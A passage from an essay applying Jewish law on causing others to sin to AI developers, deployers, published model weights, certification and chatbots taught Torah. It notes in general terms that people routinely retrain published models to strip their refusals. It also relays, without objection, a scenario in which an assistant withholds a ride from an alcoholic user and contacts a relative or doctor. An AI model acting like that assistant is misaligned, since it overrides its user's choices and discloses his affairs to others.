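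By that test, a user who asks for a fraudulent appeal is the person most responsible for it. If the deployer's hidden instructions push honest users to exaggerate, the deployer is most responsible. If the model invents illnesses without being asked, suspicion falls on the developer. But *lifnei iver* also applies to people who are less responsible. In a note, Nevins quotes Maimonides on a man who tells his friend to smash someone's dishes and promises that he won't have to pay. The friend must pay anyway, but the man who told him to do it is his "partner in the sin", because he made a blind person stumble. One person's guilt doesn't reduce the other's, so a deployer's guilt wouldn't clear a developer who had knowingly helped.

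Nevins also discusses an article by Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka in *Tehumin*, an Israeli journal of Jewish law, about damage by self-driving cars. The Hazon Ish had held that someone who sets a car or a motorized plough going is liable for what it does even after he takes his hands off the controls. Sprung and Malka think a self-driving car is different. They cite Nahmanides, who contrasted an ox under the yoke, which is like a tool in a craftsman's hand, with a pack donkey that walks on its own. They liken a self-driving car to the donkey and conclude that passengers aren't liable for accidents they couldn't have foreseen. Nevins praises the article but complains that it ignores how to design the cars.

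Nevins worries most about machines whose actions nobody is responsible for. If weapons could choose human targets on their own, he writes, commanders might use them without fear of being held responsible. He therefore rules that people must authorize any use of lethal force. Abaye's rule could leave a similar gap in responsibility for less violent harm, since on the simple explanation a developer can avoid responsibility by selling through an unwitting deployer.

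Nevins also imagines a future AI assistant that has noticed its user is an alcoholic and won't drive him to a liquor shop until it has consulted a relative or a doctor. This is a modern version of refusing wine to a nazirite, except that the assistant also involves someone else.

### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish them. Anyone with suitable equipment can then run the model without the developer's involvement and train it further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

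If a fraudster downloads the weights himself, the developer can't appeal to *lifnei delifnei*, because there is no middleman. The developer has to rely instead on the rules about doubtful requests, which are lenient when a thing has many innocent uses.

If someone else removes the model's refusals and posts the altered copy, and the fraudster uses that copy, the case looks more like the frankincense. The person who altered the model may have wanted it for research or for writing violent fiction. On the simple explanation, if he did no wrong, neither did the developer who supplied him.

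The Rashba would ask how likely the harm was. People routinely remove the refusals from published models, so a developer can hardly call that step unlikely. It is harder to say how often anyone then uses an altered copy to hurt people. The Rashba's own example suggests looking at how people usually use these copies, since he judged the sale of meat by how people in the town usually shopped and did not ask what the particular supplier intended.

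The case of the meat also suggests a distinction between kinds of alteration. The forbidden nerve was already in the meat when the Jew sold it. Similarly, if a model could already explain how to make a nerve agent when the developer published it, and someone later removed only its refusal to do so, the developer supplied the dangerous part. If someone taught the model the chemistry after publication, the developer's share of the responsibility is much smaller.

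The law of damages has a similar test. Nevins gives the example of a person who lights a fire in his yard in a way that is normally safe. If an unusually strong wind carries it next door, he isn't fully liable. By analogy, he would be liable if the wind were ordinary, and removing a model's refusals is now common enough to compare to an ordinary wind. The comparison has limits, because the law of damages decides who pays for damage, and because removing refusals, unlike wind, is a human choice.

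A developer who sells access to a model can cut off a deployer when he learns of abuse, but once he has published the weights he can't recall the copies, just as Rabba couldn't get his donkey back. He should therefore check the model for dangerous abilities before he publishes.

### Printers and heresy

The fullest Jewish discussion of what AI builders owe the public appeared in two parts in an Orthodox newspaper, and it starts from Jewish communities' history of dealing with publishing. Jewish Vues' *Judaism and AI Design Ethics Part 1* compares AI systems to book publishers, because both gather information and distribute it to people who may not be able to tell fact from opinion.

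The essay has no byline on Jewish Vues' website. Its author is probably Gil Student, a rabbi at the Orthodox Union who writes a column for the paper. Another essay the paper posted without a byline, *Can You Teach Torah to AI?*, appeared elsewhere under his name.

The essay has few precedents to work with. One is in the *Shulchan Arukh*, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code (Orach Chaim 307:16). Karo writes that those who write, copy and, "needless to say", print erotic romances cause the public to sin. He evidently didn't think that a printer could excuse himself because somebody else had written the book.

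The other main precedent is a ruling by Moshe Feinstein from the 1970s on a Torah commentary ascribed to Judah the Pious, a medieval German rabbi. Feinstein insisted that the work was a heretical forgery and forbade Jewish publishers to print it. The ban applied even if they cut the openly heretical passages, because the rest might still mislead readers. The essay infers that AI builders must worry about the outlook implicit in their systems' answers as well as plain errors.

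It doesn't mention *lifnei iver*, though the idea of causing others to sin is close to it. It also treats "AI builders" as a single group and doesn't discuss how a developer's duties differ from a deployer's.

The essay acknowledges an obvious weakness in the comparison. A publisher settles the words before printing them, whereas an AI system has more independence in what it says. A developer may never see a given answer, which depends partly on the user's question. The publisher of a heretical book knows which page is heretical, but a developer might know only that one answer in a thousand will be bad.

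The developer still has some responsibility. Craig Frank points out in a blog post for The Times of Israel that anyone who offers such a system widely has to decide what it should refuse and how it should treat sensitive subjects. In that respect a developer is like a newspaper owner who hires the writers and sets the house rules but doesn't read every article. The owner is more clearly responsible for the rules, and for a pattern of bad articles once he has noticed it, than for any one sentence.

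Feinstein's ruling is the hardest to apply to AI. If a publisher must withhold a whole book because the remainder *might* mislead someone, a developer could never release a model, since no filter catches everything. But Feinstein also let the owner of a wedding hall rent it to people who would probably break Jewish law there. The difference may be that he considered the forged commentary harmful in itself, while a hall has many good uses. A general-purpose assistant is closer to the hall, although a chatbot built to spread heresy would be closer to the forgery.

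### Approving text that nobody has written yet

Jewish Vues' *Judaism and AI Design Ethics Part 2* turns from publishers to their customers. It argues that rabbis could seldom control printing because Jewish printers didn't always obey them and authors could go to Christian printers. Isserles even conceded, by the same argument from rival suppliers, that Jewish merchants could sell forbidden books to outsiders who could buy them elsewhere, although people frowned on it.

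Sapir (2023) describes a city whose rabbis forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six of them, and threatened offenders with a ban. Printing flourished anyway, which supports the essay's general point.

So the rabbis wrote approbations, letters at the front of a book assuring readers that it contained nothing heretical or harmful. The essay compares these letters to the symbols that certify kosher food, and proposes that Orthodox Jews likewise demand a certified "kosher AI". Its builders would have to ensure accuracy, filter out dangerous outlooks and follow ethical guidelines that meet traditional values.

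The essay cites a dispute over two Venetian editions of Maimonides' code, one of which copied the other, as evidence that customers can enforce a standard. The publishers weren't Jewish and wouldn't listen to a rabbi, so Isserles told the Jews of Poland to buy only the legitimate edition. This shows that a rabbi could direct customers' spending, but it is weaker evidence about harmful content because the dispute was over copying.

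A rabbi's approbation works for a book because he can read it first. Student (2025) thinks Jewish law may allow religious books written by an AI if senior scholars review and approve them. But nobody can review an assistant's answers in advance. Kosher supervision is a better model, since an inspector checks a factory's ingredients and methods without checking every tin, and returns later to check again. Certifiers could similarly test an assistant with thousands of questions and repeat the test after each update.

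Certifiers would have to approve the finished product, because a deployer can change how an assistant behaves by rewriting its instructions. Similarly, a kosher symbol on a bag of flour doesn't make a cake baked with it kosher. If a model's weights are published, a certificate would cover only the original version, not copies that people have altered.

A collection of articles from the Rabbinical Alliance of America (2026) shows why customers might want some assurance. It describes an AI-generated "Rabbi Menachem Goldberg" who has about 100,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok and sells guides to prosperity for $9.99 and $19.99. In one video he misquotes the verse about the blind, saying that the Torah forbids putting a stumbling block before "another". In an interview in the same collection, Student asks who stands behind an AI's advice and makes sure it is given responsibly, and he says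 both creators and users have duties. The Orthodox Union responded with an app called Ohrbit, whose chatbot draws on more than 100,000 recorded lectures and explains why users should also ask a rabbi.

### Teaching Torah to a machine

No later rabbinic ruling seems to apply *lifnei iver* to the people who build AI. According to the Rishonim Podcast's *Rabbinic Discourse on Artificial Intelligence is Upside-Down (Part 1)*, the debate over whether AI can help people keep or break commandments has mostly concerned Torah study. Rabbis have also discussed whether to trust AI with questions of Jewish law. In *AI Paskening Halacha*, Chaim Hillel Raskin says that AI can't replace a rabbi, partly because it can't easily judge how observant the questioner is.

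In Jewish Link's *Can You Teach Torah to AI?*, Student explicitly discusses *lifnei iver* in connection with AI, but with the AI as the one receiving help. The Talmud restricts teaching Torah to non-Jews, and Student asks whether the restriction covers a chatbot. Hagigah 13a seems to forbid the Jew to teach, while Sanhedrin 59a seems to forbid the non-Jew to learn, so a Jew who teaches him would break *lifnei iver*. Student reasons that if *lifnei iver* were the only problem, a Jew could teach an AI, because it presumably isn't bound by any prohibition on learning.

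The Tosafists held that both bans apply, so in their view teaching an AI might still be wrong. As Student understands Maimonides, the restriction exists because non-Jews may not study Torah as an act of religious devotion. An AI has no devotion, which suggests that teaching it is allowed. Feinstein applied the restriction only to people who intend to teach a non-Jew. A Jew who discusses a text with a chatbot is trying to learn something himself, so Student tentatively permits it.

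He doesn't consider what the AI might do with the lesson. If a developer trains a model on the conversation, the model could later teach the same material to a non-Jewish user. On the simple explanation of Abaye's rule, the original teacher doesn't violate the ban, because the machine in the middle can't sin. The Rashba would ask how likely the lesson was to reach such a user, and for a popular chatbot that is very likely. But a machine that only relays what it has learned may be just a courier, in which case even the simple explanation wouldn't excuse the teacher.
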